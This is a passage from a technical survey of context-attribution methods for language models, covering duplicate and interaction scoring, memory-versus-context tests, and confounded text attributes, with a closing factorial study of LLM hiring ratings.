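An appendix breaks the RISE results down by type of change, with much better numbers than those in the table. Dup-Split is 0.07 for duplication, 0.10 for paraphrasing and 0.06 for reordering, and rank stability is between 0.69 and 0.74. An average can't lie outside the range of its parts, so the two sets of figures can't describe the same measurements.

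A further test used 30 prompts with overlapping retrieved passages and compared the effect of removing the two highest-scoring units with that of removing the two lowest. For RISE, the difference was 3.79 (standard deviation 5.48), and an index of how far overlapping passages split the credit was 0.0139 (standard deviation 0.0749). Leave-one-out, a simpler method, gave the same four numbers, so the test shows no advantage for RISE. The RISE scores in this test were probably just leave-one-out scores divided by their total.

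One example in the paper uses a single prompt with a system instruction, three passages and a question. Perturbation assigns 0.92 of the credit to the question and 0.08 to one passage. RISE-Lite, a lightweight version of the method, assigns about 0 to the question, 0.27 to the instruction, and 0.21, 0.39 and 0.12 to the passages. Sengupta and colleagues consider the perturbation result a failure because removing the question disrupts the answer regardless of the evidence. Their objection is fair if the goal is to compare passages, but keeping the question in place, as ContextCite does, solves the problem.

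The question's score of zero is also hard to explain under RISE's definition. SQuAD has several questions about each paragraph, and the paragraph doesn't reveal which one the user chose, so the question should carry a lot of unique information about the answer. RISE is clearly defined, but these experiments give little reason to think that the computed scores follow the definition.

### Scoring duplicates together

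The same appendix suggests a better way to score duplicates, which is to apply the formula to a whole group of units. The group's score is the information that its members together add to the rest of the prompt, so a pair of duplicates gets full credit for the fact they share. The group's score is also never lower than any member's. This follows from the chain rule, because the group's information is what the other members provide without unit i, plus Δ(i). It doesn't require the extra assumption that Sengupta and colleagues think it does.

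The equivalent for a single prompt is to remove the whole group G:

group score = v(N) − v(N∖G)

In the bridge example, removing passages A and B together lowers v from 1 to 0, so the group scores 1, while leave-one-out gives each passage 0. The result is the same for five copies, and scoring each group takes only one extra run.

Aas and colleagues instead compute a Shapley value for each feature and add up the values within each group. They were concerned that a list of the ten most important features could leave out a large set of related features if none of them made the top ten alone. They used the absolute value of Kendall's tau to measure how closely each pair of features in their mortgage data was related, then repeatedly merged the most closely related groups. This turned 28 features into 12 groups. They used the same groups for every customer so that explanations would be comparable.

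Adding the scores works for two duplicates, since ½ + ½ = 1, but it can fail when the answer also depends on another passage. In the question about the architect's birthplace, suppose that two passages, rather than one, name the architect. The answer then needs the birthplace passage and at least one of the two that name the architect.

With ordinary Shapley values, the birthplace passage gets all the credit unless it is added first, so its score is 2/3. The other two passages share the remaining 1/3. If only one passage had named the architect, it and the birthplace passage would each have scored 1/2. Adding a duplicate therefore raises the birthplace passage's score even though that passage didn't change, and summing the duplicates' scores doesn't correct this.

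Owen values fix this. The game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced them in 1977 for players who belong to unions. Like Shapley values, they average over random orders, but only those in which each group's members arrive one after another.

| Score | Each passage naming the architect | Those passages together | Birthplace passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, one passage names the architect | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
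| Shapley, two passages do | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Owen, two passages do | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley, five passages do | 1/30 | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| Owen, five passages do | 1/10 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Owen values also need fewer runs. For ten passages in five groups of two, they require 192 subsets instead of 1,024. An analyst who only wants a score for each group needs 32.

The main weakness of all these methods is that someone must choose the groups. In the bridge example, grouping A with B gives scores of 1 for the pair and 0 for passage C. Grouping A with C gives 0 for that pair and 0 for B, because each removal leaves one copy of the date. Grouping all three gives 1 but doesn't show which passage mattered. Aas and colleagues call their own choices "not canonical in any sense", and even their automatic rule for the number of groups has a setting the user can adjust.

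Analysts working with text usually have no table of past prompts from which to compute correlations, so they would probably group passages by how similar they look. This can put contradictory passages in the same group, such as "The bridge opened in 1931" and "The bridge opened in 1913". It can also separate passages that may lead the model to the same date, such as the first of these and one saying that the bridge opened in the same year as the Empire State Building. It therefore seems wise to report the groups with the scores and to check whether a different grouping changes the conclusion.

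### Measuring interactions

A group score doesn't show how the members of the group are related. Removing two passages lowers v by 1 both when they are duplicates and when the answer requires both. The interaction term from the first section separates these cases. When no other units are present, it is v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅), which equals −1 for duplicates and 1 for complements. With ten passages, computing it for every pair takes 56 runs: one with no passages, ten with one and 45 with two.

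When there are more than two copies, the interaction between any two depends on what else is in the prompt. With five copies, a pair has an interaction of −1 if the other three are absent and 0 if at least one of them is present, because the answer then no longer depends on the pair. An interaction index averages over the possible combinations of the other copies, called backgrounds. The Banzhaf index weights all eight backgrounds equally, and the other three copies are all absent in only one, so each pair gets −1/8. The Shapley interaction index gives more weight to the smallest and largest backgrounds, so each pair gets −1/4.

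An index computed only against the empty background can make redundant inputs look complementary. For three copies of the same input, it assigns 1 to each copy, −1 to each pair and +1 to the triple, for a total of 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. The triple's +1 only corrects for the pair terms, which subtract too much.

### Finding interactions in long prompts

Checking every combination soon becomes impossible. A prompt of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and about 75 million sets of five. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid the full search by assuming that only a few combinations matter and that most of these are small. They write v as a sum with one term for every set of units T:

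v(S) = Σ over T of F(T) × (−1)^|S∩T|

The second factor is 1 if an even number of the units in T are present and −1 if an odd number are. This is a Fourier transform for functions of on-off switches. The coefficients for two passages are as follows.

| Coefficient | Duplicates | Answer needs both |
|---|---|---|
| F(∅) | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| F({1}) and F({2}) | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| F({1, 2}) | −1/4 | 1/4 |

The single-unit coefficients are the same in both columns, and multiplying them by −2 gives the weights of ½ that a coin-flip surrogate assigns in both cases. The pair's coefficient differs between the cases, and multiplying it by 4 gives the interactions of −1 and 1. In general, the Banzhaf interaction of a set T is (−2)^|T| × F(T), where F(T) is the set's coefficient.

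SPEX finds the large coefficients even when their positions aren't known in advance. It first masks units in patterns that sort all the coefficients into 256 bins. The runs give only the sum of the coefficients in each bin, but because most coefficients are close to zero, many bins contain just one large coefficient.

SPEX identifies which set that coefficient belongs to by repeating the runs with certain units switched from present to masked or the reverse. The coefficient's sign flips if its set contains an odd number of the switched units, so the pattern of flips identifies the set. Kang and colleagues choose the switches with a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code, so that the set can still be identified when a few signs are wrong. They then subtract the coefficients they have found, which often isolates others, and repeat the process until they find no more.

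The procedure uses three different sortings and takes roughly

3 × 256 × 5 × log₂(n)

runs for n units. That is about 25,000 runs for 100 units and 38,000 for 1,000. The number hardly grows with the length of the prompt, but it is very large compared with the 32 to 256 runs in the tests of ContextCite.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, on HotpotQA and on DROP, a set of reading questions that require counting or sorting. SPEX was up to about 20% better than methods that score units singly at predicting the model's output when random units were masked. In one HotpotQA prompt with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

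This agreement is encouraging, but it tests which sentences SPEX selects more than how it says they interact. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the human annotations are a flat set of sentences, while SPEX returns logical combinations. A list of three sentences doesn't show whether all three are needed or whether one could replace another. The review also notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

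### Fewer runs with decision trees

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of runs about tenfold by using another regularity. When a set of units has a large coefficient, the smaller sets inside it usually do too. They checked this on a sample of film reviews and captioned images. When they removed one unit from a set with one of the largest coefficients, the smaller set also had one of the largest coefficients more than 80% of the time.

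ProxySPEX starts with random maskings, like an ordinary surrogate. It then fits gradient-boosted trees, a series of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Such trees are good at building large combinations out of smaller ones. ProxySPEX can then calculate the Fourier coefficients exactly from the fitted trees without running the language model again, and keeping about 200 of them loses little accuracy.

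With between 2 and 8 times n·log₂(n) runs, or roughly 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 units, ProxySPEX predicted masked outputs about 15% to 25% better than LASSO. LASSO stopped improving as the runs increased, which is what one would expect if the remaining error came from interactions. In most of these tests SPEX itself didn't have enough runs to beat LASSO at finding influential units, so an interaction method on too small a budget can be worse than a plain linear one. (It is unclear which models produced the question-answering results, as the main text names Llama models with 8 billion parameters and the appendix one with 3 billion.)

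Butler and colleagues show that the trees do badly on artificial functions made of ten random five-way terms with no smaller terms inside them. This matters little for the cases in this section, because duplicates and complements both have coefficients of equal size for every smaller set and so fit the assumption perfectly. The conversion formula in their appendix is a more practical concern. It gives −2F(T) as the Banzhaf interaction for sets of any size, which is right for single units but would give a pair of duplicates +½ instead of −1.

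Heavy repetition is a problem for both methods. With two copies of a fact, adding the pair term to a linear surrogate makes the fit exact. With five copies, an exact fit needs 31 coefficients besides the constant, all of the same size. A linear surrogate explains only 16% of the variance, adding pairs raises this to 48%, and adding triples raises it to 81%. A short list of interactions is therefore a poor description of even a simple rule like "any of the five is enough." Informative prompts are also scarce. With ten copies, only about five of 5,000 random maskings would remove them all. The same arithmetic applies when an answer needs five or ten passages at once.

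A negative interaction suggests redundancy only when each unit raises v by itself. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. When asked whether it is true that one should not pull the lever, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among the two uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Together, these words seem to evoke the familiar version of the puzzle and push the model towards the wrong answer. The interaction is negative because v measured support for the right answer, not because the words are redundant. It would be positive if v had measured support for the wrong answer.

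Butler and colleagues had a related problem when measuring interactions among training images. They classified pairs as redundant or synergistic by the sign of their interaction, but the pair classified as synergistic for one picture of a frog consisted of redundant images of birds. They attribute this to strong interactions among larger sets of those images.

### A surrogate that doesn't query the model

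All the methods so far run the model many times on altered versions of the prompt. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, collect 20,000 ordinary prompts and responses in advance and learn from those. Their first network assigns an energy to each combination of prompt and response, with low energy meaning that the two fit together. It learns by comparing real pairs with mismatched or partly masked ones. A second network then selects the prompt sentences that explain a chosen response sentence. Its training minimises

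energy(selected sentences, target) − energy(unselected sentences, target) + a penalty for selecting many sentences

This method needs only text, and once trained it makes no further calls to the language model. Rezaee and colleagues calculate that after 20 prompts it has used less compute in total than a version of LIME with 1,000 runs per prompt.

It doesn't report interactions between prompt sentences, however. The first network processes all the sentences together, so its energy can depend on combinations of them, but the second returns only one number per sentence. The training objective favours selecting both copies of a repeated fact, because its second term discourages the unselected sentences from fitting the target, and they would still fit it if one copy stayed unselected. The user then sees two selected sentences and can't tell whether they are duplicates or complements.

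In a test on short biographies by Llama-3.1-8B, the model wrote one new biography from only the selected sentences and another from all the rest. A separate model judged how far each one implied the original target sentence. The score was 0.620 with the selected sentences and 0.512 without them, a gap of 0.108. The gap was 0.131 for black-box LIME and −0.244 for random selection. Measured by sentence-embedding similarity, the method fell much further behind LIME, at 0.023 against 0.301. The score of 0.512 is high for prompts that lack all the supposedly important sentences. Other sentences may have supplied the same facts, or, as Rezaee and colleagues suggest, Llama may have relied on its memory.

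### Listing the alternatives

For many purposes, listing all the minimal sufficient sets of units is clearer than dividing the credit among units. A set is sufficient if the model still gives the original answer when only those units are present, and it is minimal if removing any one of them changes the answer. The list shows which units can replace each other. Listing the minimal removals, which are the smallest sets of units whose removal changes the answer, also helps.

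| Passages | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal removals |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both give the date | {A}, {B} | {A, B} |
| P names the architect, R gives the birthplace | {P, R} | {P}, {R} |
| P and Q name the architect, R gives the birthplace | {P, R}, {Q, R} | {R}, {P, Q} |

The last row, which was the difficult case for Shapley values, takes one line here and needs no decision about groups. If a model repeats an error from five documents, the first list would contain five sets of one document each, and the second would contain a single set of all five.

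An analyst can find one minimal set by starting with the full prompt and removing each passage in turn, putting it back only if the answer changes. With ten passages this takes ten runs, and it works with a commercial model that returns only text. Trying the passages in a different order may lead to a different set. To look for alternatives more systematically, the analyst can permanently remove one member of a known set and search again. The full list of minimal sets can be too long to be useful. If any five of ten passages were enough but four were not, it would have 252 entries.

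In long prompts, a surrogate can do part of the search. Butler and colleagues use their fitted coefficients to calculate which r units would change the output most if removed together. Removing those units changed the model's actual output more than removing the units chosen by LASSO. The selection depends on the surrogate's accuracy, so it makes sense to check the chosen removal by running the actual model.

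The search assumes that adding a passage never makes a correct answer wrong. But if another passage gives the date as 1913, the model may answer correctly from A alone and wrongly from A plus that passage. Because the search removes one passage at a time, it can then stop at a set that still contains a smaller sufficient one.

If the analyst judges sufficiency by the answer's probability rather than by whether the model gives that answer, the minimal sufficient sets also depend on a cutoff. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.95 with both passages A and B and 0.88 with either alone. With a cutoff of 0.85, {A} and {B} are separate alternatives. With a cutoff of 0.90, the only minimal set is {A, B}, which could suggest that the model needs both passages to answer. Trying several cutoffs would reveal this dependence. If the model can answer without any passage, the only minimal sufficient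 set is the empty one, which is correct but uninformative.

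## Passages that repeat what the model already knows

An analyst can delete every copy of a fact from a prompt, but if the model learned the fact in training, another copy remains in its weights. Suppose a user asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. The prompt contains passage D, which gives the year as 1932, and passage E, which describes the view from the top. The table compares removing each of these with removing the only passage that dates the Kelder Bridge, which is invented and so can't be in any training data. The score is the drop in log-probability. (The probabilities are made up.)

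| Passage removed | Probability of the answer before | After | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelder Bridge, the date | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.58 |
| Sydney Harbour Bridge, the date (D) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Sydney Harbour Bridge, the view (E) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

D and E have almost the same score, although D states the answer and E is irrelevant to it. A low score can therefore mean that a passage is irrelevant or that it repeats what the model already knows.

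Changing the scoring rule doesn't help. Testing each passage alone gives full credit to a passage that another one repeats, but not to D, because the model can answer from memory without any passages. A Shapley calculation averages a passage's effect over the different orders in which passages can be added, but the model's weights are present from the start in every order. D would get half the credit if it could be added before the weights in half of the orders, but the model can't run without its weights.

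Cohen-Wang and colleagues regard low scores as correct when a model answers from memory, since the method should then attribute the statement to no part of the context. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) take a similar view in *Attributing Response to Context*. They remove one sentence at a time and measure how far the model's output probabilities shift, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the probabilities stay the same. They suggest marking an answer as "low-evidence" if every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, because either the model answered from memory or the passages were irrelevant.

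Repeated passages can also make every score low, though removing all the passages at once would rule this out. If the answer survives that test, the model didn't need to read the date in D, but it may still have done so.

### One model before and after learning the material

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied the overlap between passages and the model's knowledge by putting that knowledge into the weights. They distinguish two meanings of "contribute": a passage's text can change the output, or the knowledge in it can support the answer. When the weights contain the same knowledge, a passage can support the answer without its text changing the output. A system that drops low-scoring passages could then discard the evidence a reader needs to check the answer.

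The researchers used multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity and two collections of documents on the subject. They fine-tuned three models (trained them further) on one collection and withheld the other. In tests without passages, fine-tuning raised LLaMA3-8B's accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%, so the models learned the material. Each of the 1,987 questions came with six passages, three from each collection, which GPT-4o had joined into one readable document.

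Trinh and colleagues tested four attribution methods: ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out. TracLLM repeatedly splits the context in half and keeps the highest-scoring parts, combining leave-one-out with testing each part alone. TokenShapley isn't a black-box method because it compares the model's hidden states, which are its internal lists of numbers.

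The first two measures ask whether a method found the passages that the original model needed for a correct answer. For a method's k highest-scoring passages,

sufficiency = (accuracy with only those k − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

necessity = (accuracy with all − accuracy without those k) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

The third measure is the rank-biased overlap between a method's rankings of the passages before and after fine-tuning. It counts the passages the two rankings share in their top one, top two and so on, and gives each step half the weight of the one before. Identical rankings score 1.

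| Method | Ranking agreement, LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Sufficiency of top three, Qwen3-32B | Necessity of top three, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

TracLLM was best at finding useful passages. On Qwen3-32B, its top three passages alone gave the whole benefit of the context, but removing them lost only 44% of that benefit, so the other three passages must have contained much of the same information. The figures for LLaMA3-8B are less precise. For three of the four methods, they are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests that the context's total benefit was only eight questions or eight percentage points.

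Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.3 on average, so the lowest agreement figures are barely better than chance. Fine-tuning may not be the only reason agreement is low. ContextCite's random deletions add some noise, and if a model changes its answer after fine-tuning, ContextCite has a different response to explain. A useful control would be to fine-tune the same models on unrelated text and see how much the rankings change.

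The scores are more direct evidence. After fine-tuning, they shifted downwards for the three methods that use log-probabilities, as one would expect if the updated weights made the passages less necessary. TokenShapley's scores hardly changed.

Trinh and colleagues argue that a faithful method should give a passage the same rank whether or not the model already knows its content. That is reasonable for finding supporting evidence, but a score meant to measure what the passage changes in this particular model's output should fall after fine-tuning, because the passage then has a smaller effect.

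### Sorting passages into known and new

Trinh and colleagues also tried to make each method say whether a passage's contribution came from the context or the weights. For ContextCite and TracLLM, they divided each positive score by the highest one to get a context score c between 0 and 1. The memory score was

p₀ × (1 − c)

where p₀ measures how well the model recovers the answer with no passages. The larger of the two scores decided the label. For the other two methods, a passage counted as context if it had more than an equal share of the total score.

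The labels were right about half the time, which is what guessing would achieve. The best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on LLaMA3-8B.

One weakness of the conversion is that dividing by the highest score gives the top passage a c of 1, so it always gets the context label, even if removing it has almost no effect. The conversion therefore hides low scores that might have shown that the model was relying on memory.

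The test would be hard to pass even with a better conversion. It includes only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without any passages and the original model gets wrong. The fine-tuned model therefore doesn't need a passage from the unseen collection either, even if that passage states the answer. Deletion scores measure whether the model needs a passage, but the test compares them with labels that record which collection the passage came from. A perfect measurement of every passage's effect could still score close to 0.5, so this result is weaker evidence about the four methods than the fall in their scores.

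### Replacing the fact with a false one

The value-substitution test from the first section makes the passages disagree with the model's memory. Abbas and colleagues applied it to 800 factual questions per model, as follows:

1. Ask the question with five retrieved passages and record the answer.
2. Find a number, such as a date, that appears in both the answer and the passages. Skip the case if the question contains it too.
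3. Replace the number throughout the passages, including their titles, with a false one. By default, dates move by 18 to 40 years.
4. Ask again. Count the false value as relying on the passages and the original value as relying on memory, and discard the case if the answer gives neither.

When its input gave 1967 as the release year of the first iPhone, Qwen2.5-7B repeated that date. But it still dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1977 when the year in the passages was changed to 1952.

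| Model | Claims answered from memory |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% |

In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still cited a passage, although the passages no longer contained the value.

An early version of the test gave higher rates because it changed the passages' text but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could say 2029 in its text, and a model that copied 2016 from the title would seem to be answering from memory. Abbas and colleagues found the mistake when human judges disagreed with the automatic labels. Fixing it and dropping cases where the question contained the value lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% on Llama-3.1-8B.

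Some answers don't fit either category. In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B output the false date along with the date from its memory and a note that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as relying on the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

The rate also depends on how believable the false value is. On Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when dates were moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they were moved by 120 to 200. Rejecting an absurd date is sensible, and Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the test partly measures "resistance to contradicting evidence". Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the rate too, from 5.4% with none to 12.6% with four.

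Other studies confirm that such rates depend on more than the model. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models false statements, such as a wrong capital city, and then asked for the fact. Larger models tended to answer from memory more often, but rewording the question alone could change a model's rate by up to 95 percentage points. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier experiments. Models answered from memory in 47% of cases when the false passage was the original with a name swapped, but followed the context in 96% of cases when the false passage was fluent and written for the purpose. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the false evidence.

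### Predicting the source from scores

Abbas and colleagues then used the results of the substitution test as labels and tested whether attribution scores could predict them. They paired each claim answered from memory with each claim answered from the passages and measured performance by AUROC, the share of pairs in which the method rates the first claim as more likely to come from memory, with ties counted as half. On Qwen2.5-7B, 35 claims came from memory and about 390 from the passages, giving nearly 14,000 pairs.

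| What the method compares | Mean AUROC over six models |
|---|---|
| output at the disputed token, with and without the passages | 0.79 |
| output over the whole sentence, with and without the passages | 0.67–0.70 |
| log-probability with and without one passage (leave-one-out) | 0.61 |

Leave-one-out scores ranged from 0.541 to 0.667 across the models. ContextCite scored 0.507 with 64 altered prompts per claim on Qwen2.5-7B, the only model on which Abbas and colleagues ran it. How much a passage contributes to an answer is therefore a poor guide to which source the model follows in a conflict.

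The method in the top row measures the passages' effect only on the token that carries the disputed value. In "The bridge opened in 1932", most of the words would be easy to predict with or without the passages, so averaging over the whole sentence dilutes the effect on the date. One version measures entropy, which is low when the model gives one token most of the probability and high when it spreads the probability over many. If the passages hardly change the entropy at the date, the model was probably already confident about the date without them.

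In practice, no one specifies which number the detector should check. When Abbas and colleagues scored every number in the answer and used the most suspicious one, AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

### What the model knew and what it used

The better detectors work mainly by measuring what the model had already learned. Abbas and colleagues split Qwen2.5-7B's claims by whether the model could produce the value without any passages.

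| Could the model answer without passages? | Claims | Answered from memory in the test | Followed the false passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 220 | 29 | 191 |
| no | 205 | 6 | 199 |

Knowing the answer makes the model more than four times as likely to rely on memory. But it answered from memory on only 13% of the 220 claims it knew, so even a perfect detector of knowledge would be wrong about the other 87% if used to predict reliance on memory.

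Checking only whether the model could answer without the passages would give an AUROC of about 0.67 on these numbers, well above ContextCite's 0.507. Among the claims the model already knew, where this check gives the same answer every time, the token-level method's AUROC fell from 0.776 to 0.651. The method may still beat chance because it reflects how confident the model was in each memorized answer. Confident answers are probably harder to override.

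Abbas and colleagues conclude that their detector isn't accurate enough to use. When they flagged the most suspicious claims, at most 45% of the flags were correct on any model.

In ordinary prompts, passage D and the model's memory agree, which makes it even harder to test whether the model uses what it knows. Changing the date in D creates a conflict that the original prompt didn't have, as with passages A and B in the first section. A model might normally recall the date without relying much on D, yet follow D when it contradicts the model's memory.

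### Choosing a check

The three checks need different kinds of access and answer different questions.

| Check | Needs log-probabilities | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| ask again without the passages | no | whether the model could have answered from memory |
| replace the fact with a false one | no | which source the model follows when they disagree |
| compare the disputed token with and without the passages | yes | how much the passages changed the model's confidence in it |

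Asking the model the same question without the passages is the easiest check and should probably accompany any attribution score. If the model fails without them, its memory can't explain a low score, though repetition among the passages still could. If it succeeds, low scores for D and E are uninformative, and the analyst has to read the passages to see which one supports the answer. With log-probabilities, the same comparison shows how much of the answer's probability the passages could have added.

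A model that fails once to give a fact may still know it, because a different wording might bring it out. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) therefore ask for the fact in three formats and count it as known if the model gives it in any of them.

The no-passage check also makes substitution results easier to interpret. Fouilhé and colleagues found that several small models almost never answered from memory when given a false statement about a book's author. Those models couldn't name the authors without the false statement either, so they had no memory to answer from. *FIDES* (2026) uses the check when building a test set of conflicts, dropping questions that the model can't answer without a passage. This accounted for 38% of rejected questions, more than any other reason.

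Substitution works with a commercial model that returns only text, but it requires generating one new answer for each fact, and the analyst must be able to replace that fact cleanly. About 70% of the short factual answers that Abbas and colleagues collected contained a suitable number, compared with 16.5% of long explanations. An analyst should replace every mention of the fact, try more than one false value and report how far each is from the true value.

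The token-level comparison takes only two scoring runs, one with the passages and one without, but the interface has to return probabilities for an answer the analyst supplies. An interface that returns log-probabilities only for generated text isn't enough, because the model may write something different without the passages.

Brink and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hidden states of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to tell whether an answer came from memory or from the passage. In each training example, only one source was available. They either removed a memorized name from the passage, so that the answer had to come from memory, or kept a name that the model hadn't memorized, so that the answer had to come from the passage. On new examples of the same kind, the classifier scored up to 0.96 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives both sources equal weight.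 When both sources could supply the answer, it labelled 87.1% of cases as coming from the passage. This may well be right, but it can't be checked because those cases have no independent labels.

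## Attributes that occur together in natural text

The units so far have been pieces of one prompt, but many questions about language models concern attributes of whole texts, such as whether a model gives better answers to polite requests. Another is whether a reward model, which scores answers for use in training language models, gives higher scores to long answers. An analyst can't delete politeness the way one deletes a passage, so the usual approach is to collect many texts, label each one for the attribute, and compare the outputs.

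This comparison often misleads because attributes come in bundles. Polite requests, for example, may also be longer and better spelled than rude ones.

### What a regression leaves out

Suppose a reward model's score depends on two attributes:

score = β₀ + β₁·long + β₂·positive + noise

Here "long" is 1 for long answers and 0 for short ones, and "positive" is 1 for answers with positive sentiment. An analyst who regresses the score on length alone will get, on average,

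estimate = β₁ + β₂·δ

where δ is the share of long answers that are positive minus the share of short answers that are. (For attributes with more than two values, δ is the slope from regressing the omitted attribute on the included one.) The extra term β₂·δ is called omitted-variable bias.

Suppose length has no effect on a reward model's score, so β₁ = 0, and positive sentiment adds 2 points. If 80% of the long answers are positive and 30% of the short ones are, then δ = 0.5 and the estimated effect of length is 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1. Long answers do average one point more than short ones, 1.6 against 0.6, but padding a short answer would not raise its score. Collecting more texts makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. The bias can also hide a real effect. If length added 1 point and positive sentiment subtracted 2, the same texts would give an estimate of zero.

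Adding sentiment to the regression removes this bias but makes the estimate less certain. With two attributes whose correlation is ρ, the variance of each estimated effect grows by the variance inflation factor,

1 / (1 − ρ²)

When two attributes have correlation ρ, the variance of each estimated effect in a linear regression is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. This factor is about 1.3 at ρ = 0.5, 5.3 at ρ = 0.9 and 50 at ρ = 0.99. At ρ = 0.9, the analyst therefore needs about 5.3 times as many texts to get the same precision as with uncorrelated attributes.

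A regression can separate the effects of two correlated attributes only because some answers have one attribute without the other. If half the answers are long, half are positive and ρ is 0.9, only one answer in 20 is long and negative or short and positive. More runs can often compensate for the variance inflation, but these few answers may well be unusual in other ways.

A regression also leaves out any attribute that no one labeled. *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text* (Tierney, Katta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of angry reviews, which tend to contain profanity. An analyst who labels anger but not profanity will measure some mixture of their effects.

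Political scientists have the same problem when they study how people respond to texts. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, point out that a researcher can make an advertisement more negative only by changing its words, which may change something else too. Randomly assigning readers to texts makes the groups of readers comparable, but the texts can still differ in more than the attribute being studied. A language model is the same "reader" for every text, so only the differences between texts remain a problem.

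Fong and Grimmer show that such studies rely on two assumptions. The first, which they call "no aliasing", is that any unmeasured attribute that varies along with the measured one has no effect. The second, "no interaction", is that the measured attribute has the same effect whatever the rest of the text contains. A study needs this second assumption to generalise from a single text per condition. Of the 51 articles they reviewed from two leading journals, aliasing could have affected 29, and 47 used only one text per condition (counts calculated from their reported percentages).

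One remedy is to write many versions of each text, so that incidental features vary and the analyst can adjust for them. By this standard, one polite prompt and one rude prompt are weak evidence about the effect of politeness, even if the analyst runs each a thousand times.

### Varying attributes independently

An analyst who can write the texts can remove the correlations. A full factorial design uses every combination of the attributes' values. A conjoint design draws profiles at random, usually choosing each attribute independently. Either way δ is zero (apart from chance in the conjoint design), so a simple comparison of averages no longer picks up the effects of the other attributes in the design.

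The quantity that these designs usually estimate is the average marginal component effect. For an attribute with two values,

effect = Σ over combinations b of P(b) × ( average output with the attribute and b − average output without it and with b )

where b is a combination of all the other attributes. As *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains, one changes a single attribute, holds the others fixed, and then averages over their joint distribution. This is the marginal definition of a missing feature, applied to attributes.

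In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) used a full factorial design to study how Gemini 2.0 Flash rates freelance software developers. They built 10,800 candidate profiles from values found on a European freelance marketplace and paired each with 16 project descriptions, for a total of 172,800 pairs. The model rated every pair three times on a 10-point scale, where 2.5 means a 25% chance of hiring. The table shows how the score changed relative to a well-matched European man with a master's degree.

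| Change to the candidate | Change in score |
|---|---|
| too little experience | −2.25 |
| no reputation on the platform | −1.2 |
| skills far from those required | −0.7 |
| prefers remote work when the project is on-site | −0.5 |
| daily rate above or below the target | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| female name | +0.002 |
| Arabic name | +0.001 |

A weighted sum of the attributes explained 90% of the variance in the scores, so the model behaved almost as if it were adding up points. On the real marketplace, experience, reputation and daily rate are probably correlated, and it would be hard to separate their effects with a regression on past decisions.

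Varying attributes independently doesn't remove the associations the model learned in training. Gemini penalised rates below the target, sometimes with the explanation that a low rate "may indicate limited experience", although each profile stated the candidate's experience. So the effect of a rate or a name includes whatever the model infers from it.

The averages also depend on the mix of profiles. For a candidate who matched the project in every respect, an Arabic name lowered the score by 0.026. Too little experience cost candidates with Arabic names 0.071 less than it cost the others, so among inexperienced but otherwise matching candidates, the name raised the score by 0.045. One in three profiles had too little experience. Ignoring all other interactions, the average effect of the name is therefore

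−0.026 + 0.071/3 = −0.002

If only one real applicant in ten lacked experience, it would be −0.019. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the model applies "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" to different groups. That seems too strong for effects this small, since a change of 0.026 is about a quarter of a percentage point in the hiring probability. But the example shows that an average near zero can combine effects in opposite directions.

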